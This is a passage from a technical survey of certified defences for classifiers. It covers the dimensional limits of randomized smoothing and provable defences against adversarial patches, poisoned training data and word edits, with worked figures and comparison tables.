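*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) varies the noise between pixels instead. The certified region is an ellipsoid, longer in the directions with more noise, and the largest ball inside it depends on the pixel with the least noise. If the multipliers of σ range from 0.5 to 2, a 90% vote at σ = 0.5 allows a change of 1.28 to the noisiest pixel, but the ball has a radius of only 0.32. Lin and colleagues list this method at 74.0% for radius 1 on CIFAR-10, which can be compared with the figures in the table only if the radius is that of the ball.

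### Cheaper certificates

Some methods save samples without weakening the guarantee. *RRISE* (2026) describes methods that spend fewer samples on easy inputs or reuse results from a related classifier. Voracek's method uses confidence bounds that remain valid however often the sampler checks them, so sampling can stop as soon as there are enough votes. In tests by Lin and colleagues, this method cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds and left certified accuracy almost unchanged.

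Lin and colleagues go further with Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which replaces the noisy runs with a calculation. It runs the network once on the clean image and measures how its internal features respond to tiny input changes. Assuming the features respond in proportion to larger changes too, it estimates a bell curve for the class scores under noise. It approximates this curve with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of proportions that add up to one. It then quickly draws 100,000 samples from this distribution and applies the usual confidence bound and radius formula. Certification takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, one network ran 494 times as fast as with ordinary smoothing.

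The method does not preserve the formal guarantee, although Lin and colleagues write that it does. Its confidence bound covers errors in sampling the Dirichlet distribution, while the theorem requires the votes of the real network under real noise. They prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the bell curve when the scores vary little, but this proof does not cover the assumption of proportional response. The method also does not reduce the certified radius to account for either source of error. In their own results for CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, real sampling certified 8.4% of images at radius 0, and the approximation certified 85.4%. So for most of the images the approximation certified, real sampling did not find the required majority vote. The method may still be useful as a fast estimate.

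Zargarbashi and colleagues openly give up part of the guarantee. Their proxy certificate approves a prediction if the network's score for the predicted class on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run full smoothing on 200 to 500 unlabelled images of the kind the system will receive, then choose a value at which the proxy approves only a few of the images that smoothing could not certify. This limits the share of future inputs for which the proxy approves a prediction that an attack within the radius can change. The default limit is 5%.

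An attack can raise the proxy's approval rate, so the threshold needs a safety margin, which the smoothing theorem provides. To keep the rate at 5% under an attack of length r, the rate on clean images must be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). At σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. The calculation adds one false approval as a precaution, so proving a rate of 0.08% takes about 1,200 images even if the proxy makes no mistakes.

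On ImageNet, the proxy needed 51 runs of the network per picture, 50 of them to find the label, while full smoothing used 2,000. Certified accuracy for a noise-trained network fell from 56.1% to 48.5% at radius 0.14, and from 47.6% to 28.0% at radius 0.5. The system can run full smoothing whenever the proxy rejects an input. At radius 0.14, this combination approved slightly more pictures than smoothing alone and averaged 829 runs per picture, but the weaker 5% guarantee still applies.

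The 5% is an average over all pictures, including those the proxy rejects. At radius 0.14 the proxy approved 56% of pictures, so up to 9% of its approvals could be false under the guarantee, although the measured rate was much lower. Some classes may also have a higher error rate than others. Full smoothing limits the chance of a false certificate to 0.1% for each picture separately, even one an attacker chose. The proxy's guarantee assumes that the original pictures are drawn in the same way as the calibration pictures. An attacker who can choose which picture to alter can pick one the proxy is likely to approve wrongly, so the proxy suits monitoring and bulk screening better than systems where a single false approval does serious harm.

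## Where does randomized smoothing provably stop working?

Gaussian smoothing certifies ℓ2 balls, but an attack that may change every pixel slightly is bounded in ℓ∞. Changing each of d coordinates by ε changes the input by ε√d in ℓ2, so a certified ℓ2 radius r guarantees only r/√d in ℓ∞. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 coordinates, √d is 388. With 100,000 samples at σ = 0.5, smoothing can certify an ℓ2 radius of at most about 1.9, which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 1.25/255, little more than one brightness step.

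Certifying the usual budget of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 votes agreed, σ would have to be 3.2, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 is easier because its images are smaller, so the required radius is 0.43 for 2/255 and 1.74 for 8/255.

A better conversion cannot avoid the loss, because the linear cat-or-dog classifier from the first section has its boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 1.62 and an ℓ∞ distance of 7.5/255, which is the ℓ2 distance divided by √3072.

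### Why other noise does not help

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give similar guarantees for other balls. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube, so an obvious candidate is uniform noise, which adds a random number between −λ and λ to each coordinate and so fills a cube around the image. An attack that moves coordinate i by vᵢ shifts this cube. The old and new cubes share a fraction

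(1 − |v₁|/2λ) × (1 − |v₂|/2λ) × … × (1 − |v_d|/2λ)

of their volume. Smoothing relies on this overlap, because the attack cannot change the votes cast there. For a CIFAR-10 image with λ = 1, changing every coordinate by 2/255 makes each factor 0.996, but the product of all 3,072 factors is about 0.000006. The two clouds of noisy copies are almost completely separate, so the votes in one reveal almost nothing about the votes in the other.

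Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that every noise distribution has a version of this problem. They consider guarantees that hold for any base classifier whenever the winning class leads by more than δ. (A vote of 75% to 25% is a lead of 0.5.) The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose an allowed attack changed the probability of some set of noisy inputs by more than δ. A base classifier could then treat that set differently from all other inputs, so that the attack overturned a lead larger than δ. The guarantee therefore requires every allowed attack to change every such probability by at most δ.
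2. Consider the noise along the direction of one attack. An interval as long as the attack can hold at most δ of the probability. Otherwise, moving from that interval to an almost empty one far away would reveal a larger change. The noise must therefore spread over a distance of roughly the attack's length divided by δ.
3. The corners of the ℓ∞ ball are far from its centre. At least d/2 attacks, all at right angles to each other, have an ℓ2 length of at least ε√(d/2). In two dimensions, (ε, ε) and (ε, −ε) are such a pair.
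4. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared spreads in these directions add up, to a total proportional to ε²d². Divided among d coordinates, this is a variance proportional to ε²d, so the typical noise on each pixel must grow like ε√d.

Under an ℓ2 budget, no attack has an ℓ2 norm above ε, and the noise per pixel can stay constant as the dimension d grows. Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √d gives an ℓ∞ guarantee close to the best that smoothing can achieve.

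*Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) reached a similar result for a family of noises that includes Laplace noise (more sharply peaked than Gaussian), Gaussian noise and, as a limit, uniform noise. Hayes studied ℓp norms, which sum the p-th powers of the changes and take the p-th root. These norms approach ℓ∞ as p grows. Even with noise matched to ℓ4, his bound contains the squared ℓ2 length of the attack, which grows with the number of pixels, d. Hayes notes that Kumar and others, using the same family, found that the certified radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), or 1/√d for ℓ∞.

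Some formulas for the certified radius do not show its dependence on the dimension d. For example, a table by Hong and colleagues includes noise whose density falls exponentially with its largest coordinate, at a scale λ. The ℓ∞ radius for this noise is λ·ln(1/(2(1 − pA))), which does not contain d. But the largest coordinate is typically about dλ, so keeping the noise on each pixel fixed means shrinking λ, and therefore the radius, in proportion to 1/d.

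### What exactly is ruled out

The broadest theorem comes from Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. It applies even if the defender chooses a completely different noise distribution for every input. They ask two things of a useful smoothing scheme:

- **Robustness:** if an input gets a vote share of at least 1/2 + s, every input within ε of it gets at least 1/2, whatever the base classifier is.
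- **Accuracy:** for any two inputs at least 1 apart, there is some base classifier whose vote shares on them differ by at least a fixed amount.

If s is small compared with that fixed amount, ε can be at most a constant divided by √d for ℓ∞, and at most a constant for ℓ1 and ℓ2. Gaussian noise achieves these rates, so other noise can improve only the constants.

The theorem therefore rules out large ℓ∞ certificates that use only the base classifier's vote shares under noise. It shows only that some base classifier with the same votes would have adversarial examples, not that the smoothed classifier in question does. The proof covers two classes, but Yang and colleagues point out that it also applies to current certificates for more classes, which bound the top two classes separately.

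Neither theorem gives a useful threshold for a particular image size. Yang and colleagues leave their constants unspecified, and Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise theirs. For a budget of 8/255 and a lead of 0.5, the bound by Blum and colleagues requires typical noise of only 0.09 per coordinate on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on ImageNet, whereas Gaussian smoothing needs 2.6 and 18.

Noise can also hide every pixel without hiding the information a classifier needs. Suppose a base classifier calls an ImageNet-sized picture "bright" if its average value is above 0.5, and a picture averages 0.6. No ℓ∞ attack smaller than 0.1, or 25.5 brightness steps, can change the label. Gaussian noise with σ = 12 makes each pixel unrecognisable, but averaging 150,528 values reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.03, so the classifier is right on 99.9% of noisy copies. The standard formula then gives an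 ℓ2 radius of 38.8, which is enough to guarantee the full ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

This does not contradict Yang and colleagues, because noise this heavy does not meet their accuracy condition. Two pictures that differ only in one value, black in one and white in the other, have an ℓ∞ distance of 1, but no base classifier can reliably tell them apart under this noise. Yang and colleagues call the condition "very mild", but it seems rather strict for photographs, since a single pixel rarely decides what a picture shows.

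An experiment by Blum and colleagues fits this reading. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels per side and raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The certified accuracy curves stayed similar, which they took as support for a radius proportional to σ/√d. The result also suggests that a classifier can tolerate more noise when the extra pixels mostly repeat the same content. The extra pixels in a real high-resolution photograph also carry detail, which heavy noise destroys.

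For Gaussian noise, a known upper bound on the certified ℓ2 radius does not shrink as the number of pixels, d, grows. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites this bound by Wu and others, which applies to any continuous noise that is symmetric about zero. Under the bound, the certified radius is below 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a slightly larger share of the noise than the winning class's share of the votes. With Gaussian noise, that ball's radius is about σ√d, so the √d cancels and the bound is about 5σ.

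### Smoothing can erase a class

Heavier noise can also shrink a class's decision region, the set of inputs that get its label. Suppose a base classifier for CIFAR-10 labels everything within an ℓ2 distance of 27 of some image "cat" and everything else "dog". At σ = 0.5 the noise has a typical length of 27.7, and its length varies little because the images have so many dimensions. Only about 2% of noisy copies of the central image stay inside the region, so the smoothed classifier labels that image, and every other, "dog". This happens even though the region's radius is far larger than any radius smoothing could certify at this σ.

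Smoothing does not move the boundary of a half-space, but it tends to favour classes that surround others over classes with compact regions. Training on noisy images can counteract this by teaching the base classifier to label noisy copies of a cat image "cat" too.

### Ways around the barrier

A certificate can use more than the vote shares. Suppose "cat" gets 90% of the votes, and measurements also show that this share does not change, to first order, when the input moves slightly in any direction. This rules out the usual worst case, a half-space, where the share starts to fall as soon as the input moves towards the boundary. The worst remaining case is a slab between two parallel boundaries, each 1.64σ from the input, so the certified radius rises from 1.28σ to 1.64σ.

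Higher-order certificates, developed by Mohapatra and others in 2020, and *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) both follow this general approach. The gain of 28% in this example is small next to the factor of 388 lost on ImageNet. Richer information could help more but takes more computation. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that collects many statistics about the base classifier and runs 100 times slower than methods that use only vote shares.

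The theorem by Yang and colleagues already allows for noise fitted to the input, so fitting the noise does not avoid the theorem's limit. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that earlier work by Súkeník and others found a similar dependence on dimension for input-dependent noise and for noise that varies between coordinates. The ℓ∞ guarantee for the asymmetric noise of Hong and colleagues still contains the factor 1/√d.

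Another shortcut is to discard noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure and compute vote shares from the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can produce false certificates. In its one-dimensional example with σ = 1, the system keeps only copies below −1, which it labels 0, and above 1, which it labels 1. At the input −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the label changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. Measuring each label's share of all copies, including the discarded ones, gives the correct radius of 0.1. The paper also reports label changes inside such false radii for a published image classifier with a confidence filter.

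Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the number of dimensions before smoothing. For example, a defender could average each 7 × 7 block of a 224 × 224 picture to get a 32 × 32 thumbnail. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no average does either, so the attacker's ℓ∞ budget stays the same while √d falls from 388 to 55. An ℓ2 radius of 1.9 on the thumbnail then guarantees 8.7/255 on the original. However, the classifier receives only the thumbnail. Adding noise with σ = 3.5 to the full picture and then averaging gives the same result as adding noise with σ = 0.5 to the thumbnail, so the defender has only chosen in advance which details to lose. *Projected Randomized Smoothing* uses the data to make this choice, removing features that vary little between images but that attackers can exploit.

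### Why smoothing works for ℓ1

Uniform noise works well for ℓ1 but fails for ℓ∞. The shared fraction of the two cubes is at least 1 − (|v₁| + … + |v_d|)/2λ, and an ℓ1 budget limits this sum however many pixels the image has. The vote share can therefore change by at most the ℓ1 length of the attack divided by 2λ, which gives a certified radius of 2λ(pA − 1/2). Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the same sum can reach dε, which grows with the dimension d.

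Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, removed the sampling error as well. Their method works as follows when λ is at least 0.5:

1. Give every pixel value a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 2λ. A threshold below 1 splits the brightness range into two parts.
2. Replace the pixel value by the midpoint of its part. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, 0.3 becomes 0.25. If the threshold is above 1, the value becomes 0.5 and carries no information.
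3. An attack changes the replaced value only if the threshold lies between the old and new pixel values. For a change of vᵢ, the probability of this is |vᵢ|/2λ. Adding these probabilities over all pixels gives the same limit as for uniform noise.

The sum in the last step is valid even if the thresholds depend on each other, so the method can derive all of them from one random number by adding a fixed offset for each pixel. Since brightness comes in whole steps, this number needs only 2λ × 255 possible values, and the computer can try every one. At the highest noise level tested, this took about 3,100 runs of the network instead of 100,000, and 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 13.44. Ordinary uniform noise does not allow this shortcut, because its guarantee can fail when the noise on different pixels is linked.

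The table shows certified accuracy at four ℓ1 radii, with the best noise level for each. The uniform-noise rows include training that penalises different outputs for clean and noisy versions of the same image. The deterministic row comes from Levine and Feizi, and the others from Yang and colleagues.

| Data | Method | Radius 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace noise | 61% | 39% | 16% | 3% |
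| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 70% | 60% | 47% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Deterministic thresholds | 72% | 63% | 51% | 36% |
| ImageNet | Laplace noise | 48% | 40% | 26% | 14% |
| ImageNet | Uniform noise | 60% | 55% | 48% | 39% |

ImageNet images have 49 times as many coordinates as CIFAR-10 images, but the certified radii are similar. The radii are still small in absolute terms. A radius of 4 allows 1,020 brightness steps in total, enough to change four colour values from minimum to maximum or a third of a CIFAR-10 image's values by one step each.

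### Does the barrier belong to the threat or to the method?

This barrier is a limit of randomized smoothing rather than of robust classification in general. The brightness classifier withstands the same ℓ∞ attack at any image size, and methods without noise can certify robustness at budgets where smoothing's vote shares give only weak guarantees. SortNet, for example, certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Whether high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable for every classifier is a separate question about how data are distributed.

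The barrier also matters less at small budgets than one might expect from the theorems. Blum and colleagues used Gaussian smoothing to certify 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, with 78.8% clean accuracy. That was the best result in their 2020 comparison, and it is a few points below the 66.04% of the best ReLU network in the 2026 benchmark. At 1/255 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 19% or more, which compares well with the 13.96% from De Palma's certified training, although De Palma used smaller images. At 8/255 on ImageNet, neither approach comes close to a useful certificate, so that threat remains open, although the theorems rule out only smoothing.

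## Which attacks on image patches, words and training data have provable defences?

The attackers considered so far may change every part of an input, but only slightly. In many practical attacks, the attacker changes only a small part but can change it by any amount, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign, swapping a few words in a message, or planting a few examples in a model's training data. Most provable defences against such attacks rely on counting votes.

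### The voting argument

Suppose 100 classifiers vote on whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and an attacker can control at most 10 of them. Switching one classifier's vote from "cat" to "dog" cuts the lead of "cat" by two votes, so the attacker can cut it by at most 20. If "cat" led by more than 20 votes before the attack, it still wins.

This argument doesn't depend on how the classifiers work, so each can be a network too large for any verifier to handle. The defender only has to prove how many votes the attacker can affect. An attack here leaves most votes unchanged, whereas in Gaussian smoothing it shifts every noisy copy of the input.

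### Voting on strips of an image

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image where the attacker can set each pixel to any value. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, classify an image many times, each time from one vertical strip with everything else hidden. An image w pixels wide has w such strips, since a strip that runs off one edge continues at the other. If the strips are s pixels wide and the patch is m pixels wide, the patch overlaps m + s − 1 strips.

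A CIFAR-10 image has 32 overlapping strips, one starting at each column of pixels, and each strip gets one vote. If the strips are 4 pixels wide, a 5 × 5 patch touches 8 of them. Switching those 8 votes to another class reduces a lead by 16, so a vote of 25 to 7 for "cat", which is a lead of 18, is safe from any single 5 × 5 patch.

An earlier method kept a few scattered pixels instead of a strip, but a patch is more likely to overlap scattered pixels than the same number of adjacent ones. In an 8 × 8 image with a 3 × 3 patch, four random pixels overlap the patch 46% of the time, while a 2 × 2 block overlaps it 25% of the time. Strips and blocks also have so few positions that a computer can try them all. The certificate then has no sampling error, which is why the method is called derandomized smoothing.

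On CIFAR-10 with a 5 × 5 patch, Levine and Feizi's method reached 57.6% certified and 83.8% clean accuracy. The first certified patch defence, which used interval bounds, had reached 30.3% and 47.8%. On ImageNet, with a patch covering about 2% of the picture, Levine and Feizi's method reached 13.9% certified and 44.6% clean accuracy. The method classifies narrow strips of the picture, and a strip often shows too little to tell 1,000 classes apart.

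### Two rounds of masking

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, hide the patch instead of most of the picture. They don't know where the patch is, so they use a set of masks large enough that every possible patch lies completely inside at least one. For a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 picture, 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels are enough. The method works with any classifier:

1. Classify the picture 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
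2. Otherwise, take each answer that differs from the majority. Keep its mask in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn, and classify again. If all these answers agree with the first one, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

A picture has a certificate if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under all 666 combinations of two masks. The proof rules out a wrong answer at each step. In step 1, the answers can't all agree on a wrong label, because at least one mask hides the whole patch and so gives the correct label. In step 2, a wrong minority answer fails because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. In step 3, a wrong majority would make the correct label a minority answer. Step 2 would then have already returned the correct label, because once the first mask hides the patch, adding any second mask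 gives a clean picture with two masks, which the classifier labels correctly.

So the attacker may control 35 of the 36 first-round answers. The defence needs only one answer that the patch cannot affect, and a way to recognise it.

The table shows results on ImageNet for a patch covering about 2% of the picture.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strips, original version | 44.4% | 14.0% |
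| Strips with a vision transformer (ViP) | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser, trained on the worst masks | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |

Without a defence, the same classifier has 84.8% clean accuracy, so PatchCleanser lowers it by less than one percentage point. The fourth row uses a training method from *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023). They search for the pair of masks that makes each training image hardest to classify, then train on the masked image.

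PatchCleanser's main drawback is speed, as it takes 0.67 seconds per picture. Using fewer, larger masks cuts this to 0.08 seconds but lowers certified accuracy to 44.3%. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation by masking inside the network. Each output of the early layers depends on only a small region of the picture, so a patch corrupts few of them. These layers run once, and only the later layers run again for each mask. The fastest versions take about as long as an undefended network.

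*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% certified accuracy for the same patch size with a single round of masking, but its proof is incomplete. Its theorems show only that each possible patch is hidden by a fixed number of masks, six in the main tests. The method returns a class that gets exactly six votes, and otherwise the majority class. Suppose the six masks that hide the patch give "dog", and the attacker leaves one other vote for "dog" and changes the rest to "cat". "Dog" then has seven votes, so the method returns the majority class, "cat". Xiang and colleagues measured 74.3% for an older one-round method that only detects patches, and the CertMask figure may also reflect a weaker guarantee.

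### Patches in use

PatchCleanser's certificate requires the clean picture and its true label, which a deployed system doesn't have. The system could instead check whether all two-mask answers agree with the classifier's answer on the unmasked input. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that this check fails whenever a patch has fooled the classifier on a picture that had a certificate, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original label and the answers then disagree. PatchCleanser still returns the right label, but the user gets no proof that it is right.

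MRCert can issue a certificate for a picture that already contains a patch. It looks for one mask after which any three further masks leave the label unchanged. Finding such a mask proves that no further patch could change the label. Restoring the original pixels changes only one patch, so the original picture must have the same label. MRCert can give this stronger guarantee, which covers both the clean picture and every patched version of it, for only 15.6% of ImageNet pictures, or 38.7% if the patch is 16 × 16 pixels.

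Road signs are the standard example of a patch attack, and in one respect they are harder to defend than ImageNet images. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser with a normally trained network certified at most 4.8% of German traffic signs against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. A mask over the centre hides the digits that distinguish speed limits of 30, 50 and 80. Training the network on images covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, placed more often over the centre, raised certified accuracy to 60.0% but lowered clean accuracy with the defence from 96.1% to 93.7%. The network presumably learned to use whatever parts of the symbol remain visible.

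All these proofs require the defender to know the largest patch the attacker will use. Overestimating it lowers certified accuracy somewhat, while underestimating it voids the guarantee. Xiang and colleagues also tested other patches on 500 ImageNet pictures. They certified 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the picture, but 49.8% against any rectangle of that area and 45.8% against two such squares. On the full test set, they certified 20.5% against a single square covering a quarter of the picture. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) argues that artefacts in medical images may be irregular and spread over several regions, which no single-patch certificate covers.

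### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, someone changes the training data so that the finished model makes mistakes. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, apply the voting argument to models trained on separate data:

1. Compute a number from each training example alone, such as the sum of its pixel values, and use it to assign the example to one of k groups.
2. Train one model on each group. Sort the examples first and fix the random seed, so that the same group always produces the same model.
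3. Let the k models vote on each new input.

Inserting or removing one example changes one group, and so at most one vote. This holds only because an example's group doesn't depend on the other examples. If the defender assigned examples to groups in rotation, one insertion could move all the later ones to different groups.

Suppose 250 models cast 150 votes for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 40 for other classes. By inserting or removing 45 training examples, an attacker can bring "cat" and "dog" to a tie at 105 votes each. The method settles ties in favour of the class that comes first in a fixed list. If "cat" comes before "dog", the prediction withstands 45 insertions or removals, and otherwise 44. Altering an example counts as one removal and one insertion, because the altered version may land in a different group, so the certificate covers 22 altered examples either way.

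Such a clear vote is rare on harder tasks, because each model learns from so little data. The last column of the table shows how many insertions or removals the method withstands while keeping a certified accuracy of 50%.

| Data | Groups | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
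| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The main obstacle is that a vote among k models can never withstand more than k/2 changes to the training data. To withstand poisoning of 0.1% of the data, a defender needs at least one model for every 500 examples, so each model learns from at most 500 examples on average, even if the full dataset has a billion. To withstand 1%, the maximum average is 50. Training time is less of an obstacle, since each model sees only a fraction of the data. Training all 250 CIFAR-10 models took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

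*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction takes at least n clean examples, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. It also shows that, if the conjecture is true, partitioning is already optimal up to a constant factor, provided each model uses the most data-efficient learning method. Better certificates would then have to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples.

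Results for a weaker attacker support this view. If the attacker can change labels but not images, all the models can share features learned from the full set of images without labels, so each model needs only a few labels. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 groups, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy with this method, and the predictions for half the test images withstood 392 changed labels. The same number of groups gave no useful certificate against an attacker who could insert images.

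Partitioning also gives pessimistic guarantees, because it assumes that a single poisoned example can change any model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. In some cases, this analysis gave stronger guarantees with 10 groups than partitioning alone gave with 1,000. The exact calculation applies to changed labels and to idealised networks of infinite width. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses every example in several models according to a fixed pattern. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies the training process itself and could be combined with voting.

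The guarantee extends to some backdoors, in which poisoned examples teach a model to react to a trigger, such as a small yellow square. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not work without poisoned data. Under that condition, the vote on an input with the trigger is the same as it would have been with clean training data. Voting also works for networks of linked items. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) assigns each link to a group based on the features of the two items it joins, so a poisoned link can again affect only one model.

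### Changed words and characters

The distance measures used for pixels don't suit text, because a small change to a word's numerical code may not produce a word. Researchers therefore define attacks on text by the edits the attacker may make.

In the simplest case, the attacker can only replace each word with a synonym from a fixed list. A sentence of 20 words with five substitutes each has 6²⁰ versions, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, but interval bounds can cover all of them in one calculation. A network represents each word as a list of numbers. Suppose "good" is (0.8, 0.3), "fine" is (0.5, 0.4) and "decent" is (0.6, 0.1). The smallest box around these three points runs from 0.5 to 0.8 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.4 in the second. The verifier passes such a box for every word through the network. If the correct class has the highest score throughout the resulting range of outputs, no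 choice of synonyms changes the label. The box also contains points that match no word, such as (0.5, 0.1), so the verifier can fail to certify a sentence that no substitution would break.

Inserted and deleted words need a different method because they shift every word after them. *AdaptDel* (2025) covers insertions, deletions and substitutions by smoothing with random deletions alone. It deletes words at random from many copies of the text, classifies what is left of each, and takes a vote. The attack does not affect any copy that has lost all the changed words.

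Suppose the defence deletes each word with probability 90%, and 98% of the copies of a film review get the label "positive". An attacker replaces six words. All six are missing from 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the copies, so the labels of those copies don't change. Even if the other 47% all get a different label, "positive" keeps at least 51% of the vote. With seven replaced words, the unaffected share falls to 48%, and the proof no longer guarantees a majority. The same calculation shows that six edits of any kind can't change the majority label. The defender estimates the vote by sampling, as in Gaussian smoothing.

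At this deletion rate, a 200-word review shrinks to about 20 words, which may be enough to judge its tone, but a 10-word sentence shrinks to one. AdaptDel therefore varies the deletion rate with the input.

A Lipschitz bound can certify a text classifier without sampling. Rocamora and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, measure an attack by its Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Their classifier, LipsLev, uses convolutional filters that read a few characters at a time, so one edit changes only a few of a filter's outputs and shifts the rest. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, which gives the whole classifier a constant of 1. If each edit can change any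 class score by at most 1, it can reduce the top class's lead over another class by at most 2, so a lead of 5 guarantees the label against two edits.

### Which of these threats are settled?

Every proof in this section depends on a limit that the attacker may have no reason to respect.

| Defence | What the attacker must respect | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | One patch of a known maximum size and shape | A larger sticker, several stickers, or coloured light over the whole scene |
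| Partitioned training data | A maximum number of inserted or removed examples | Many more examples, or tampering with a pretrained model that all groups share |
| Partitioned labels | Intact images and a maximum number of changed labels | Adding new images |
| Interval bounds for synonyms | The synonym list | A misspelling, an unlisted synonym or a new word order |
| Random deletion and LipsLev | A few edits | Rewriting the sentence |

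Of these attacks, a single small patch is the closest to being settled. The proof involves no sampling, and rounding errors matter less than for most certificates, because once a mask covers the patch, the network receives exactly the same numbers as it would from the clean picture with the same mask. The certified size is useful, since a patch covering 2% of a picture is plainly visible. At that size, PatchCleanser had 99.6% clean and 96.4% certified accuracy on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The threat is settled for tasks of this kind if the system can run the network dozens of times per picture. With 1,000 classes, more than a third of pictures have no certificate. For traffic signs the share is 40%, which is far too high for a car that relies on the classifier alone.

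Defence against a small number of changed labels is also close to settled when the defender can trust the images. On traffic signs, voting across 50 groups of training data gave 97.1% accuracy, and the predictions for half the test images withstood 25 changed labels, the most that 50 votes can guarantee. Defence against inserted examples remains an open problem for anything harder than handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, the best result covers nine changes among 50,000 training images, and the vote is right only 70% of the time.

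None of the text threats is settled. The certificates are sound for the edits they describe, but an attacker can change nearly every word of a message and keep its meaning. Enlarging an image patch, by contrast, at least makes it easier for people to notice.

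## Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy so far is about 40%, and the best accuracy under attack is about 75%. Perhaps no classifier could do much better. In 2018, four groups proved theorems that support this possibility. The theorems cover every possible classifier, but each assumes something about the data distribution.

### Why almost every point on a sphere is near the equator

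In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere lies close to any region that covers half of it. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

On an ordinary globe with a radius of 1, the northern hemisphere and all points within 0.1 of it (about 640 kilometres on Earth) cover 55% of the surface. The unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions consists of all lists of 1,000 numbers whose squares add up to 1. The squares average 1/1,000, so a typical number is about 0.032 in size. If the first number is a point's height above the equator, the heights of random points roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.032. Only about 0.08% of points are more than 0.1 south of the equator, since that is over three standard deviations from the average. The northern hemisphere and all points within 0.1 of it therefore cover about 99.92% of the sphere.

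The isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem, extends this to regions of any shape. Of all regions that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere grows the least when expanded to include every point within a given distance. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses the upper bound √(π/8) × e^(−(n−1)ε²/2) on the share of the sphere still left out, for distance ε in n dimensions. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.42%.

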